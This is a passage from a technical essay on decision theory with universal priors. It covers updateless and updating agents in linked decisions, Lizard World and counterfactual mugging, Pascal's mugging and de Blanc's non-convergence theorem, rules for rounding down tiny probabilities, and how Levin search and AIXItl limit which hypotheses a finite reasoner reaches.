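In the linked version, the agent makes rainbows even after it has learned that only puppies have value, as it would at any prior probability of the puppy hypothesis below 10/19. In the separable version, an agent that learns this makes puppies even if the prior probability was 2^-300, because rainbows are worth nothing in that world. The evidence is equally conclusive in both versions.

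### A driver who reads the policy

The game of Chicken from Macé and colleagues has the same structure. Alice gets W for winning, −S for swerving and −C for a crash. As before, the normal predictor responds to her policy and the crazy one always dares. For comparison, the last column adds a cautious driver, who can't predict anything and always swerves.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Cautious driver |
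|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | W | −C | W |
| Swerve if the other driver dares | −S | −S | W |

Suppose first that Alice faces either the crazy predictor, with probability p, or the normal one. Always daring is worth (1 − p)W − pC, and swerving when the other driver dares is worth −S. Always daring is the better policy when

p < (W + S) / (W + C)

With W = S = 1 and C = 10, the threshold is 2/11, about 18 percent. If p is 2^-300, Alice changes her policy only if the loss from a crash exceeds 2^301 − 1, about 4 × 10^90 times what she gets for winning.

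Suppose Alice has adopted the policy of always daring and then sees the predictor dare. A normal predictor never dares against that policy, so she must be facing the crazy one. In a separable decision, a hypothesis that alone explains the observation would determine the act, and she would swerve. Here she dares and crashes, because a normal predictor would also have dared if her policy had been to give way. Macé and colleagues have an agent revise its prior when it conceives of a new hypothesis, but Alice has had the crazy type in her prior all along.

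If the cautious driver replaces the normal predictor, both policies earn W against this driver, so the choice between them depends only on the crazy type. Swerving is better by p(C − S), or 9p with the same payoffs, which is positive for any p above 0, even 2^-300. That weight is now enough to make Alice swerve, though it wasn't when her opponent could read her policy. If p were 0, the two policies would tie.

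This result is fragile. Suppose there is a small probability r that the ordinary opponent can read Alice's policy after all and behaves like the normal predictor, and that otherwise it swerves. Always daring now gains r(W + S) against the ordinary opponent, so it is the better policy when

(1 − p) × r × (W + S) > p × (C − S)

With p at 2^-300, r only has to exceed about 2 × 10^-90. For r to be lower than that, Alice would have to be more certain that nobody is reading her policy than anyone could reasonably be of anything.

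The 320 replies in the bargaining example raise the same difficulty. Suppose that lowering the demand reduces the agent's payoff by 1 against an ordinary opponent and raises it by 1 against an opponent with the code of fairness. If an ordinary opponent could give the 320 fitting replies only by luck, a policy of lowering the demand after them would have an expected loss of 2^-320 and an expected gain of about 2^-300, so the agent should adopt it. But an ordinary opponent that foresees this policy has a reason to imitate the code and get the concession. If the probability that it can do so is greater than about 2^-300, the agent does better not to lower its demand.

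Once the agent's policy is to stand firm, ordinary opponents gain nothing by imitating the code, so replies that fit the code are strong evidence that the opponent follows it. The agent stands firm despite this evidence. It could do better with evidence that no ordinary opponent can fake, such as from inspecting the opponent's program. But the probability of a successful fake would again have to be below about 2^-300, and no realistic inspection is that reliable.

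These figures apply to one intricate type of opponent, but Alice's threshold of 2/11 applies to the total probability of all opponents who dare regardless of her policy. That total may not be small, since "always dare" is a very short program. Macé and colleagues say in a footnote that a predictor counts as crazy if it dares by mistake or because it wrongly predicts that Alice will swerve. Dagon, a commenter on their essay, adds that a normal opponent who committed first is indistinguishable from a crazy one. Dagon's main objection is that the right policy depends on the actual mix of opponents, which the example doesn't specify. A universal prior does supply a mix, but it is a mix of starting weights and may differ greatly from the mix of opponents Alice will meet.

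An opponent with an intricate code gets much of its influence from simpler types that would reject the same demand. Suppose a simple code rejects every demand above one half, and the intricate code rejects those and a few lower ones. The simple code may have enough weight to keep the agent from asking for more than half. Only the intricate code's own weight counts against the lower demands, and that is too little to deter the agent when the opponent reads policies.

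### Lizard World

Alice's normal predictor responds to how she steers for an obvious reason, but a universal prior also contains predictors that respond to much stranger things. *UDT1.01* points out that for any policy, one can construct an environment that gives a good outcome to agents with exactly that policy and a terrible one to all others. Over a fixed number of steps, a program for such an environment needs little more than a description of the policy and the number of steps, so simple policies are rewarded by some environments with fairly short programs.

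So an updateless agent with a universal prior never faces a perfectly separable decision. Whatever it observes, its prior includes hypotheses under which that observation never occurs but someone rewards or punishes what the agent would have done after it. If h is the only good explanation of o and has a weight of 2^-300, one of these linked hypotheses with a weight of 2^-250 can still outweigh it, because a gain of 1 under the linked hypothesis counts as much as a loss of 2^50, or about 10^15, under h.

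*In defense of open-minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior gives probability one half to Lizard World and one half to Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and reward any agent that follows the policy an updating agent would, which includes refusing counterfactual muggings. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying on Earth is worth $4,950 in expectation, so an updateless agent refuses to pay if the lizards offer more than that. It refuses even when it can see that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards around.

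Demski challenges the usual claim that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging. The claim is true only if nothing else in the prior affects the decision, which he considers a large assumption for an agent with a prior as broad as Solomonoff's. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but Demski thinks an updateless agent with such a prior will probably fail to learn because it will be obeying the arbitrary demands of imaginary beings (lizards, in his example).

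A probability of one half is not negligible. If Lizard World had 2^-300 times the weight of Earth, the lizards would have to offer about 10^94 dollars to change the agent's mind about Nesov's mugging. So at ordinary stakes, a small enough weight does protect the agent from the lizards. But the weight has to be small relative to that of the agent's actual world, which may itself have a long description. If Earth took 1,000 bits to specify and Lizard World took 900, each dollar from the lizards would count as much as 2^100 (about 10^30) dollars on Earth. An updating agent would discard Lizard World as soon as it saw Earth, so Lizard World's 100-bit advantage would no longer matter.

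#### Is this only a problem for updateless agents?

One commenter on the essay asked why updating agents wouldn't have the same problem. An updating agent might start with a high probability that a god who never intervenes in the world will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. The commenter added that a reasonable prior would presumably give such gods a low probability, which should protect both kinds of agent.

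Demski replied that updateless agents face both this problem and Lizard World, and that Lizard World is harder to deal with. An updating agent has three defenses against strange gods. Each hypothesis about a god has a likelihood function, which determines how evidence changes its probability. A simplicity prior should either give such hypotheses sensible likelihoods or penalize them for their long descriptions. And people can correct the agent's estimates of value directly through feedback. None of these defenses works against Lizard World, because likelihoods don't matter when the agent judges its policy by the prior alone, and feedback about expected values doesn't reduce a prior weight.

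The trade-off rule supports Demski's point about likelihoods, but the apple god is a poor example of their power. If a god acts only after the agent's death, the agent's observations before death are the same as they would be in a world without gods, so they can't change the odds between the two. An updating agent has to rely mostly on the penalty for complexity to discount this god. Likelihoods protect it from worlds that conflict with what it sees, such as Lizard World.

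It is less clear how well simplicity protects an updateless agent. Demski points out that the lizards in Lizard World may reward or punish behavior in a great many worlds. The hypothesis then doesn't need a long description to single out what the agent does on Earth, and can use a short rule such as "reward whoever acts as an updating agent would."

Bounded utility may help. If the lizards can give only a limited amount of utility, and they spread it over the agent's behavior in many worlds, little of it will depend on what the agent does on Earth. With a million equally important worlds, Earth's share would be one millionth, which weakens the incentive about as much as 20 extra bits of description would. Demski considers this about as reassuring as a lower prior weight, but notes a way around it. The lizards could reward only agents that refuse muggings in every other world, so that for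 an agent that does refuse in those worlds, the whole reward depends on what it does on Earth. If utility is unbounded, the lizards can also make up for a low weight with a larger reward.

#### Do opposing worlds cancel out?

Another commenter doubted that the lizards would have any systematic effect, since for every world that rewards an act there may be an anti-lizard world that punishes it. Only the difference between their total weights can influence the agent. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but still thought it unlikely that the effects would all cancel out. He expected that in many situations, such alternative possibilities would influence an agent with a broad prior more than its knowledge of its own branch would.

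A universal prior gives no reason to expect exact cancellation. Suppose Lizard World has a weight of 2^-200 and its opposite, which takes three more bits to describe, has a weight of 2^-203. If their payoffs are equal in size, seven eighths of Lizard World's influence remains. For a hypothesis with a weight of 2^-300 and similar stakes to determine the decision, the opposing worlds would have to balance to within about one part in 2^100. Short descriptions differ in length by whole bits, and nothing in the definition of the prior makes the opposing weights match that closely. But nobody can list all the linked hypotheses and add them up, so nobody knows which policy the remainder favors in any particular case.

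An argument of this kind arose in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, where Caspian introduced No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega with probability 1 − q. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − q), and refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so the agent should pay only if q is below 99/299, or about one third. If the two are equally probable, refusing is worth about twice as much as paying, so they don't cancel out. This is because No-mega always rewards refusing, while Omega rewards paying only when the coin lands heads.

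One commenter in that discussion replied that No-mega stops mattering once Omega has appeared, since Omega's existence is then close to certain and No-mega is as improbable as before. Another objected that this is updating, which an updateless agent doesn't do. The second commenter is right that meeting Omega can't reduce No-mega's weight when policies are compared. An updateless agent may still dismiss No-mega, but only because No-mega was much less probable than Omega before either appeared.

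### What survives of premise 2

For an updateless agent, the size of a weight doesn't settle whether a hypothesis matters. The agent also has to know what the rest of its prior has at stake in the same act. Suppose that one act is better under h, after o, by an amount s. Let D be the expected advantage of the alternative under all the other hypotheses, measured with their prior weights and including any effects in worlds where o never occurs. Then h changes the act only if

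2^-K(h) × P(o|h) × s > D

If D is 0, any positive weight on h is enough, provided o is possible under h. In a separable decision, strong evidence for h brings D close to 0 because the rival hypotheses make o improbable. But in a linked decision, D can remain large whatever the agent observes. Premise 2 therefore holds when a much more probable hypothesis gives the agent an ordinary reason to act otherwise after o, and s is not astronomically large.

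Even there, the agent is aware of h in some respects. Suppose Alice is committed to daring and has just seen the predictor dare. A bystander then offers her a bet on whether the predictor is crazy. A normal predictor cares only about how she steers, so she can decide on the bet separately, and only a crazy predictor would have dared against her. She will therefore bet at any odds that the predictor is crazy, but she will still dare and crash. An Alice who had never conceived of a crazy predictor would also crash, but she wouldn't know how to value the bet.

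## Very large stakes, and rules for ignoring small probabilities

Whether a weight is negligible under the trade-off rule depends on the stakes it multiplies. For an agent that values money in proportion to its amount, a trillion dollars at a weight of 2^-300 is worth about 5 × 10^-79 dollars, but 10^100 dollars at the same weight is worth about 5 billion dollars. Anyone who calls 2^-300 negligible is therefore assuming that the stakes never get that large.

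### Pascal's mugging

In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) days of happy life. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story with the same numbers. Pascal values the wallet as much as one happy day and thinks the stranger has a 10^-16 probability of keeping the promise. The offer's expected value is therefore 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. If he had named a lower probability, the stranger could have promised more.

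A universal prior does not prevent this. It gives a low probability to a story about magic powers, because the story takes many bits to describe. But *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) points out that the prior penalizes the length of a program, not the size of the world it describes. In its example, a mugger threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people in a simulation unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3^27 (about 7.6 trillion), and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion 3s. A short program can compute any of these numbers, including 3↑↑↑↑3.

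Even a very large payoff can be too small to offset a hypothesis's low prior weight. In Yudkowsky's later essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), the mugger offers to save lives. If the offer is 10^100 lives, a hypothesis that takes well over 332 bits to describe has too little weight to make it attractive, because 2^-332 is about 10^-100. To outgrow the penalty for longer descriptions, the payoff has to grow at least as fast as a double exponential, such as 2^(2^n). Suppose the opponent with the fairness code will also destroy 2^(2^20) lives if anyone breaks the code, and that this clause adds 50 bits to the 300. The weight falls to 2^-350, but the stakes rise to about 2^1,000,000, so the hypothesis now outweighs everything at stake in the negotiation.

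The earlier objection to exact cancellation also applies to the reply that the mugger could equally well do the opposite of what he promises. *Pascal's Muggle* strengthens the objection by pointing out that even if the two prior probabilities were exactly equal, the mugger's words would be slightly more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. At these stakes, even a slight difference in probability makes a large difference in expected value.

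Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help either. Russell's Pascal decides today how to answer any mugger he meets tomorrow, and the best plan by his present probabilities is to accept every offer with a positive expected gain. The decision is separable, so an updateless agent would do the same.

### Expected utilities that do not converge

An agent with a universal prior has this problem even if it never meets a mugger, because its prior already gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about one. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proves that if such an agent's utility is unbounded, no policy has a finite expected utility.

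The theorem concerns an agent that acts and receives a perception in each round. Its prior must give positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every computable rule that turns the agent's past actions into its next perception. There must also be a computable function that takes an environment's program and returns a positive lower bound on that environment's probability. Utility must depend only on the sequence of perceptions. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. Utility must also be unbounded in a way that a computer can confirm, meaning that for any number m, some finite string of perceptions provably guarantees a utility of at least m.

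The proof constructs environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

1. Given m, a computer can find perceptions worth at least m by testing all finite strings in parallel until one passes.
2. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs in some list prints. No computable function f can stay above B. If one did, a program could look up its own position n in the list and print f(n) + 1, which would make B(n) larger than f(n).
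3. For each n, some environment runs the program that prints B(n), finds perceptions worth at least B(n), and shows them to the agent. Its description is hardly longer than that program's, so its probability is at least 1/r(n) for some computable function r.
4. By step 2, B(n) is at least r(n) for infinitely many n. Each time, the product of probability and utility is at least 1.

A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 can't converge to a finite value. If utility is unbounded above, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined, and if utility is also unbounded below, expected utility is always undefined. The agent's observations never count against the environments that contribute these terms, because those environments can begin by reproducing everything the agent has already seen.

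The difference between two policies can also fail to converge, even though the environments in the proof pay out whatever the agent does and so might seem to cancel. With a few more bits, one environment can pay out only if the agent's next act is a, and another only if it is b. Subtracting the value of a policy that starts with b from that of one that starts with a then gives infinitely many terms of at least 1 and infinitely many of at most −1.

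When stakes are very large, a hypothesis with negligible prior weight can dominate a decision, whereas one the agent has never considered doesn't enter its calculation. However many hypotheses the agent has considered, longer ones can still outweigh all of them in expected utility. If it ignores hypotheses longer than 300 bits, it gets a definite answer, but a cutoff at 400 bits might reverse that answer. Predictions from the same prior do converge as longer hypotheses are included, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1.

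### Bounded utility as a cap on influence

A bound on utility gives decisions the same protection. Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let U(h, π) be the expected utility of policy π if h is true. Then

EU(π) = Σ w(h) U(h, π)

and a hypothesis of weight w contributes at least 0 and at most w. It can change the difference between two policies by at most w in either direction. If one policy leads all others by more than w when the agent leaves h out, putting h back changes nothing. If h does change the choice, ignoring it costs the agent at most w, judged by its own prior. For the fairness code, that is 2^-300 of the distance between the worst and the best possible outcome.

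The cap depends on the agent's current probability for h. After the 320 fitting replies, an updating agent gives the code a probability close to 1, so the cap no longer limits the agent. An updateless agent still uses the prior, so its cap stays at 2^-300. For a group of hypotheses, the cap is their total weight, which can be far larger than the weight of any one member.

A hypothesis whose weight is capped at 2^-300 can still matter. It can break a tie, and it can outweigh everyday stakes, which may be tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. If Pascal's wallet is worth only 10^-100 of the scale, a promise of the best possible outcome at a weight of 2^-300 is worth more in expectation than the wallet. Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that an agent with bounded utilities can still be mugged if the bound is very high.

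Kosonen also describes ethical problems with lowering the upper bound on utility. The standard axioms for expected utility already require utility to be bounded, but an agent with bounded utility must prefer saving some very large number of lives for certain to saving any larger number with a probability slightly below 1. Its choices may also depend on history. If humanity's past was probably very good, the world is probably near the upper bound already, and another great benefit would add little utility. The agent may then prefer a modest benefit that arrives only in the unlikely case that the past was mediocre.

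### Penalties that no evidence can overcome

Another way to make the sums converge is to lower the prior probability of hypotheses with large payoffs. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky develops a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. Only a few people can each be solely responsible for the fate of X others, so the chance that a randomly chosen person is in that position falls roughly in proportion to 1/X. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Alone it isn't enough, because infinitely many hypotheses could each contribute about one life in expectation. Combined with the penalty for length, it gives a hypothesis that promises X lives an expected contribution of about

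2^-K(h) × (1/X) × X = 2^-K(h)

and these contributions sum to at most 1. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to such a prior, because X can grow so fast that no computable function stays below all the weights.

If a hypothesis's prior is reduced in proportion to the number of people it says one person can affect, the prior may be too low for evidence ever to overcome. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10^100, and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. At a prior of one in a googolplex, the mugger's claim would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence to reach even odds. A brain that takes in a megabit per second receives about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. Long before the evidence was strong enough, it would be more likely that a chance rearrangement of neurons had faked it. The same penalty would make a physicist reject simple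 equations that fit all the astronomical data if they implied that people alive today could affect a googolplex of descendants.

A smaller leverage penalty doesn't cause this problem. Yudkowsky assigns a prior probability of around 10^-68 to the hypothesis that Earth's inhabitants are responsible for about 10^80 centuries of future life. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence. The fairness code, at 300 bits, is in the same range.

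For an updating agent, the term "de facto unawareness" fits the googolplex-sized penalty better than it fits a prior of 2^-300. The agent disregards the fairness code only until enough replies arrive, but it could never come to believe the physicist's equations. This leaves it even worse off than someone who has never thought of the equations, who could still give them a reasonable probability on first hearing them. For an updateless agent in a linked decision, a prior of 2^-300 can be just as permanent.

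But a hypothesis that an agent can never believe may still affect what it does. Yudkowsky also works through a version in which the sky opens and the agent pays the mugger five dollars. The sight is at least a billion times more probable if the mugger is honest, so the probability of saving X lives rises from 1/X to at least 10^9/X, and the expected number of lives saved is at least a billion. The agent pays while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind suspicious, but it isn't de facto unawareness, since someone who had never thought of the hypothesis would have no reason to pay.

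### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

Some philosophers would keep the probabilities as they are and change the decision rule. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities, because maximizing expected utility can lead them to almost certain ruin for no gain. According to Kosonen, Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rationality permits this but doesn't require it.

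The idea of ignoring small probabilities goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2^n if that takes n tosses. Each possible n adds 2^-n × $2^n = $1 to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds. The last column below gives the game's approximate value if one ignores every outcome less probable than the threshold.

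| Proposed by | Threshold | Equivalent in bits | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 17.1 | $17 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50.8 | $50 |

Buffon set the threshold at the probability that a man of 56 would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people usually ignore. Monton thinks the threshold can vary from person to person within reason. Before the replies arrive, the fairness code is far too improbable to count under any of these thresholds.

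Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason: our evidence is too coarse to distinguish very small probabilities from zero. This reason applies to people who have to guess their probabilities, but not to an ideal agent that knows its prior exactly. Russell uses a model to show that allowing for errors doesn't by itself justify rounding to zero. In it, Pascal expects the true probability that a mugger is honest to be around 10^-16, give or take two orders of magnitude, and expects his own estimates to be off by about three orders of magnitude. If he then estimates 10^-12, he should divide that by 225. He should therefore refuse an offer whose expected return seems to be 100 times his stake, but accept one whose expected return seems to be 1,000 times his stake. If he estimates 10^-20, he should revise it upward.

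#### Objections to a threshold

Any exact threshold is hard to justify. An agent with unbounded utility and Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would give up any certain good for that chance of a large enough prize, but would ignore every prize at slightly longer odds. Kosonen suggests that a vague threshold might make this change less abrupt.

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that the difficulty is general. Suppose an agent will always accept a 0.1 percent relative reduction in its chance of winning if the new prize is large enough. After about 208,000 such trades, its chance has fallen from certainty to below 2^-300. If each trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original certain prize. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that accept this conclusion reckless. A theory can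 avoid it by refusing some trade however large the new prize, which they call timidity, or by giving up transitivity. An agent that rounds small probabilities down to zero is timid at its threshold.

The results also depend on how the possibilities are divided. Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 to N, where N is so large that every outcome's probability falls below the threshold. The ticket is obviously worth having, but an agent that ignores every outcome below the threshold has nothing left to consider. The million-bit tables present the same difficulty, because each is negligible alone but they are not negligible together.

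*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes merging neighboring outcomes until each group is probable enough to count. Kosonen discusses a related rule, tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at both ends. But Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure for deciding what to ignore leads either back to reckless verdicts or to circular preferences. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, concludes that the intuitions against betting on tiny chances are untenable in their full generality. If so, discounting's failure to satisfy them all isn't a special defect of that view.

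### Before the evidence or after it

An agent can make premise 2 true by adopting a rule for ignoring small probabilities. An agent that treats every probability below 1 in 2 quadrillion as 0 chooses as it would if the hypothesis were missing, whatever the stakes. How closely it resembles an unaware agent depends on when it applies the rule.

If the agent applies the rule once, to its prior, and discards the small weights, it loses nearly every hypothesis longer than about 50 bits. Evidence can't restore them, so the agent can't update towards the fairness code, just like an agent that never conceived of it. It may also lose the true hypothesis about its own surroundings, as it would if specifying Earth took 1,000 bits.

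The agent can avoid this by keeping the small weights in its beliefs and applying the threshold only when it chooses an act. When the code is compared with the ordinary type, the posterior odds pass Monton's threshold after 250 fitting replies and Buffon's after 287. The agent is de facto unaware of the code until the odds pass its threshold, and then starts to take the code into account while it is still very improbable. This use of the threshold is also closer to what Buffon had in mind, since the daily risk of death at 56 is a probability based on evidence.

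But an agent that waits for the evidence can end up paying a fee needlessly. In an example from Kosonen (2024), *Probability discounting and money pumps*, lottery ticket A pays a great prize for guessing all seven numbers, and ticket B pays a modest one for guessing at least five. Only A's chance of winning is small enough to ignore. The agent holds B and will have the option of swapping it for A if B turns out to have at least five numbers right. A's chance would no longer be negligible then, so the agent would swap. But the agent now treats A as worthless, and keeping the option amounts to holding A, so it will pay a fee to have the option removed, even though it could have kept B for free. Kosonen's agent ignores whatever it knows won't happen, but the example works equally well with a threshold on current probabilities. Kosonen traces this kind of exploitation to violations of two standard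 axioms, Independence and Continuity.

An updateless agent can't wait for the evidence, because it judges its policy by the prior alone. If it applies the threshold to the weights of hypotheses, it removes the fairness code permanently. If it applies the threshold to individual histories instead, it removes far more, because even with an ordinary opponent, each particular sequence of 320 replies has a probability of only 2^-320. The agent would ignore every part of its policy that covers what to do after such a sequence. To avoid this, it would have to merge the histories into larger groups first, and the choice of groups would determine what it ignores.

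### Setting complex considerations aside

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) summarizes an argument that unawareness leaves people who want to benefit everyone impartially with no good reason to prefer one act to another. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (tobycrisford, EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026) responds that such people can set aside most complex considerations on grounds of simplicity. The essay defends a prior under which speculative arguments about enormous effects have little influence, but it doesn't propose a threshold for probabilities.

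The essay defines X as the difference in utility between two randomly chosen acts in a random decision. By symmetry, X is as likely to be positive as negative. The essay assumes that X has a small variance, on the order of the range of utility one person might experience. The estimate then barely changes in response to an argument that an act could change humanity's whole future, if altering an uncertain number in the argument might just as easily reverse its conclusion. Solid evidence still changes the estimate, including the measured effects of malaria nets and the small but well-supported chance that one vote decides an election.

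This is a strong assumption. If X has a standard deviation of 1, a standard inequality implies that the probability of X being at least s in size is at most 1/s², and that all differences of size s or more together contribute at most 1/s to the expected size of X. Stakes of a million or more therefore contribute at most one millionth. A universal prior with unbounded utility has no such bound, since by de Blanc's theorem even the expected values fail to converge. The essay therefore replaces that prior, and doesn't show that the universal prior's weights are negligible.

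The essay justifies the replacement on pragmatic grounds. Suppose a gambler with no knowledge of the world has seen 99 balls from a box of 100, all red. A prior that favors simple rules makes the last ball almost certainly red, but a prior that makes every possible coloring equally probable leaves the chance at one half. The gambler can never learn anything from the draws under the second prior, so the essay allows the gambler to act on the first, even without any evidence that it is correct. Kosonen argues that probabilities should respond only to reasons for belief, and so objects to a similar move, giving the St. Petersburg game a probability of zero to avoid its paradoxes. The essay answers that there may be no correct prior to find, and that people can use one set of probabilities for decisions and another for beliefs.

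Even if this answer succeeds, the low-variance prior brings back the problem of *Pascal's Muggle* when the stakes are large enough. It gives an effect of size 10^80 a prior probability of at most 10^-160, which about 532 bits of good evidence can overcome. For an effect the size of a googolplex, overcoming the prior would take at least 6 × 10^100 bits, twice as many as the leverage penalty requires.

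## Hypotheses that a finite reasoner never reaches

An ideal updating agent has the code of fairness in its prior from the start and compares every reply with the code's prediction. No real machine can do this for all hypotheses, because no algorithm can compute the universal prior. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can tell them from programs that are just slow. A computer can run more and more programs and add up the weights of those that reproduce the data. The total approaches the true value from below, but nobody can know how large the remaining error is, as Grace Solomonoff points out in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*.

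A finite reasoner has to try hypotheses in some order, and at any given time it has tried only some of them. If it starts with the short ones, and longer ones get less weight, it considers low-weight hypotheses late or never.

### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Suppose an agent is looking for a program that reproduces the opponent's replies.

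1. It runs all programs side by side, and gives each program of length l a share 2^-l of the running time. Because the programs are prefix-free, the shares add up to at most 1.
2. Whenever a program produces an answer, the agent checks it against the replies.
3. The agent stops when a program passes the check.

A program of l bits that takes t steps to run and check finishes by the time the whole search has run for 2^l × t steps. In practice the agent searches in rounds. Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, sets a time limit T, gives each candidate of probability p up to p × T steps, and doubles T if no candidate succeeds. Repeating the earlier rounds adds little time, and *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes that about half of the total time goes to the last limit.

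Solomonoff justifies this order by analogy with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but a different price and chance of winning. A gambler who always takes the bet with the highest chance per dollar spends the least, on average, before winning. In a search, the price of a bet corresponds to the time it takes to test a candidate.

| Program length | Its own running time, in steps | Steps until the search finds it |
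|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 10^6 | 10^21 |
| 80 bits | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 100 bits | 1 | 10^30 |
| 50 bits | 10^18 | 10^33 |
| 300 bits | 10^6 | 2 × 10^96 |

A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second needs about 32,000 years to perform 10^30 steps. In that many steps, an exhaustive search reaches programs of only about 100 bits, and only if they finish almost immediately, so it would not come close to reaching the code of fairness. Each doubling of computing power adds one bit, so getting from 100 bits to 300 takes 200 doublings.

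The fourth row shows that a search can fail to reach a hypothesis even when its weight isn't negligible. The hypothesis in that row is 50 bits long, so its prior probability is about 10^-15, which moderately large stakes could offset, but its program runs too slowly for the search to finish. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) connects the method with Levin complexity, a computable variant of K(h) that penalizes long running times as well as long programs.

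Some later methods avoid the factor of 2^l. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes an algorithm that searches for proofs about how fast programs run and spends most of its time on a single fast program. This moves much of the overhead into the search for proofs. *The New AI* warns that the fixed overhead of both kinds of method may make them infeasible in practice.

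The 320 replies that fit the code would convince an ideal updating agent, yet they have no effect on an agent that has searched only programs of up to 100 bits. Like an agent that never conceived of the code, it has none of the code's predictions to compare them with. But if somebody gives it the 300-bit program, it can check all 320 stored replies in about a million steps, and the odds in favor of the code over the ordinary type rise to about a million to one.

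### Smaller jumps

Ray Solomonoff, quoted by Grace Solomonoff, called the computing time such a search needs the "Conceptual Jump Size". It is T/P, where T is the time the solution takes to run and P is the solution's probability. P depends on what the searcher has already learned, so the same problem can have a huge jump size for a beginner and a small one later.

Solomonoff illustrates this with a machine that learns arithmetic notation from lines such as "35, 41, + : 76". The machine has seven symbols, three for the entries to the left of the colon and four for the arithmetic operations. If all symbols are equally probable, the program "first entry, second entry, add" has probability 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7 = 1/343. After many examples, the machine finds that the first two symbols almost always refer to the first two entries, and that the sign in the third entry nearly determines the operation.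 The correct program's probability is then close to 1, and the jump has shrunk by a factor of nearly 343.

Building blocks could bring the code of fairness within reach in the same way. Suppose the code consists of five 60-bit rules, and the agent can learn each one separately from an easier problem. Finding all five takes about 5 × 2^60, or 6 × 10^18, tests. If the agent then stores the rules in a library of 32 items, it can name each with five bits, so specifying the whole code takes only about 25 more bits. At a million steps per test, the whole search takes about 6 × 10^24 steps, well within a budget of 10^30.

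This works only if each rule improves the agent's predictions by itself. If the opponent scrambles its replies with a secret 300-bit key, and a key with 299 correct bits predicts no better than a random one, there are no intermediate steps to learn. Somebody also has to arrange the easier problems. Alex Solomonoff, quoted by Grace Solomonoff, observes that a teacher can lead a search only to things the teacher already knows. To learn something that nobody knows, the machine would have to run short searches on every piece of data it could find, which would be very slow. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) relates the best possible speed-up on a new task to the algorithmic information it shares with past data, so a code that shares none with earlier opponents is as hard to find after training as before.

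Training can even make the code harder to find. *The New AI* describes an adaptive version of Levin search that raises the probability of a program that has solved a problem and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives. If long experience of ordinary opponents lowers the code's probability by a factor of 1,000, finding it takes 1,000 times as long. The time an agent takes to reach a hypothesis therefore depends on the agent's history as well as its original prior.

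### A fixed limit on programs

Levin search would reach the code if it could run long enough, but some agents have a permanent cutoff. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes two computable relatives of his ideal agent, AIXI.

The first removes from the prior every environment whose program is longer than l bits or takes more than t steps. If l is 100, the code of fairness has a weight of exactly 0, and no number of replies can raise it. Hutter finds this version unsatisfactory for another reason. Its performance guarantee compares it only with agents that plan by brute force, and a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit is very poor at chess.

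The second, AIXItl, applies the limits to programs that choose actions. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward under the universal prior.

1. Before it starts, the agent goes through all strings of a set length and looks for proofs that a program never claims more reward than it can expect. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. It discards every program longer than l bits.
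3. In each round it runs the remaining programs for at most t steps each, and treats an unfinished program as claiming a reward of 0.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

Each round takes on the order of 2^l × t steps, and the search for proofs takes even longer. Hutter proves that the agent's claimed reward is always at least as high as that of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof.

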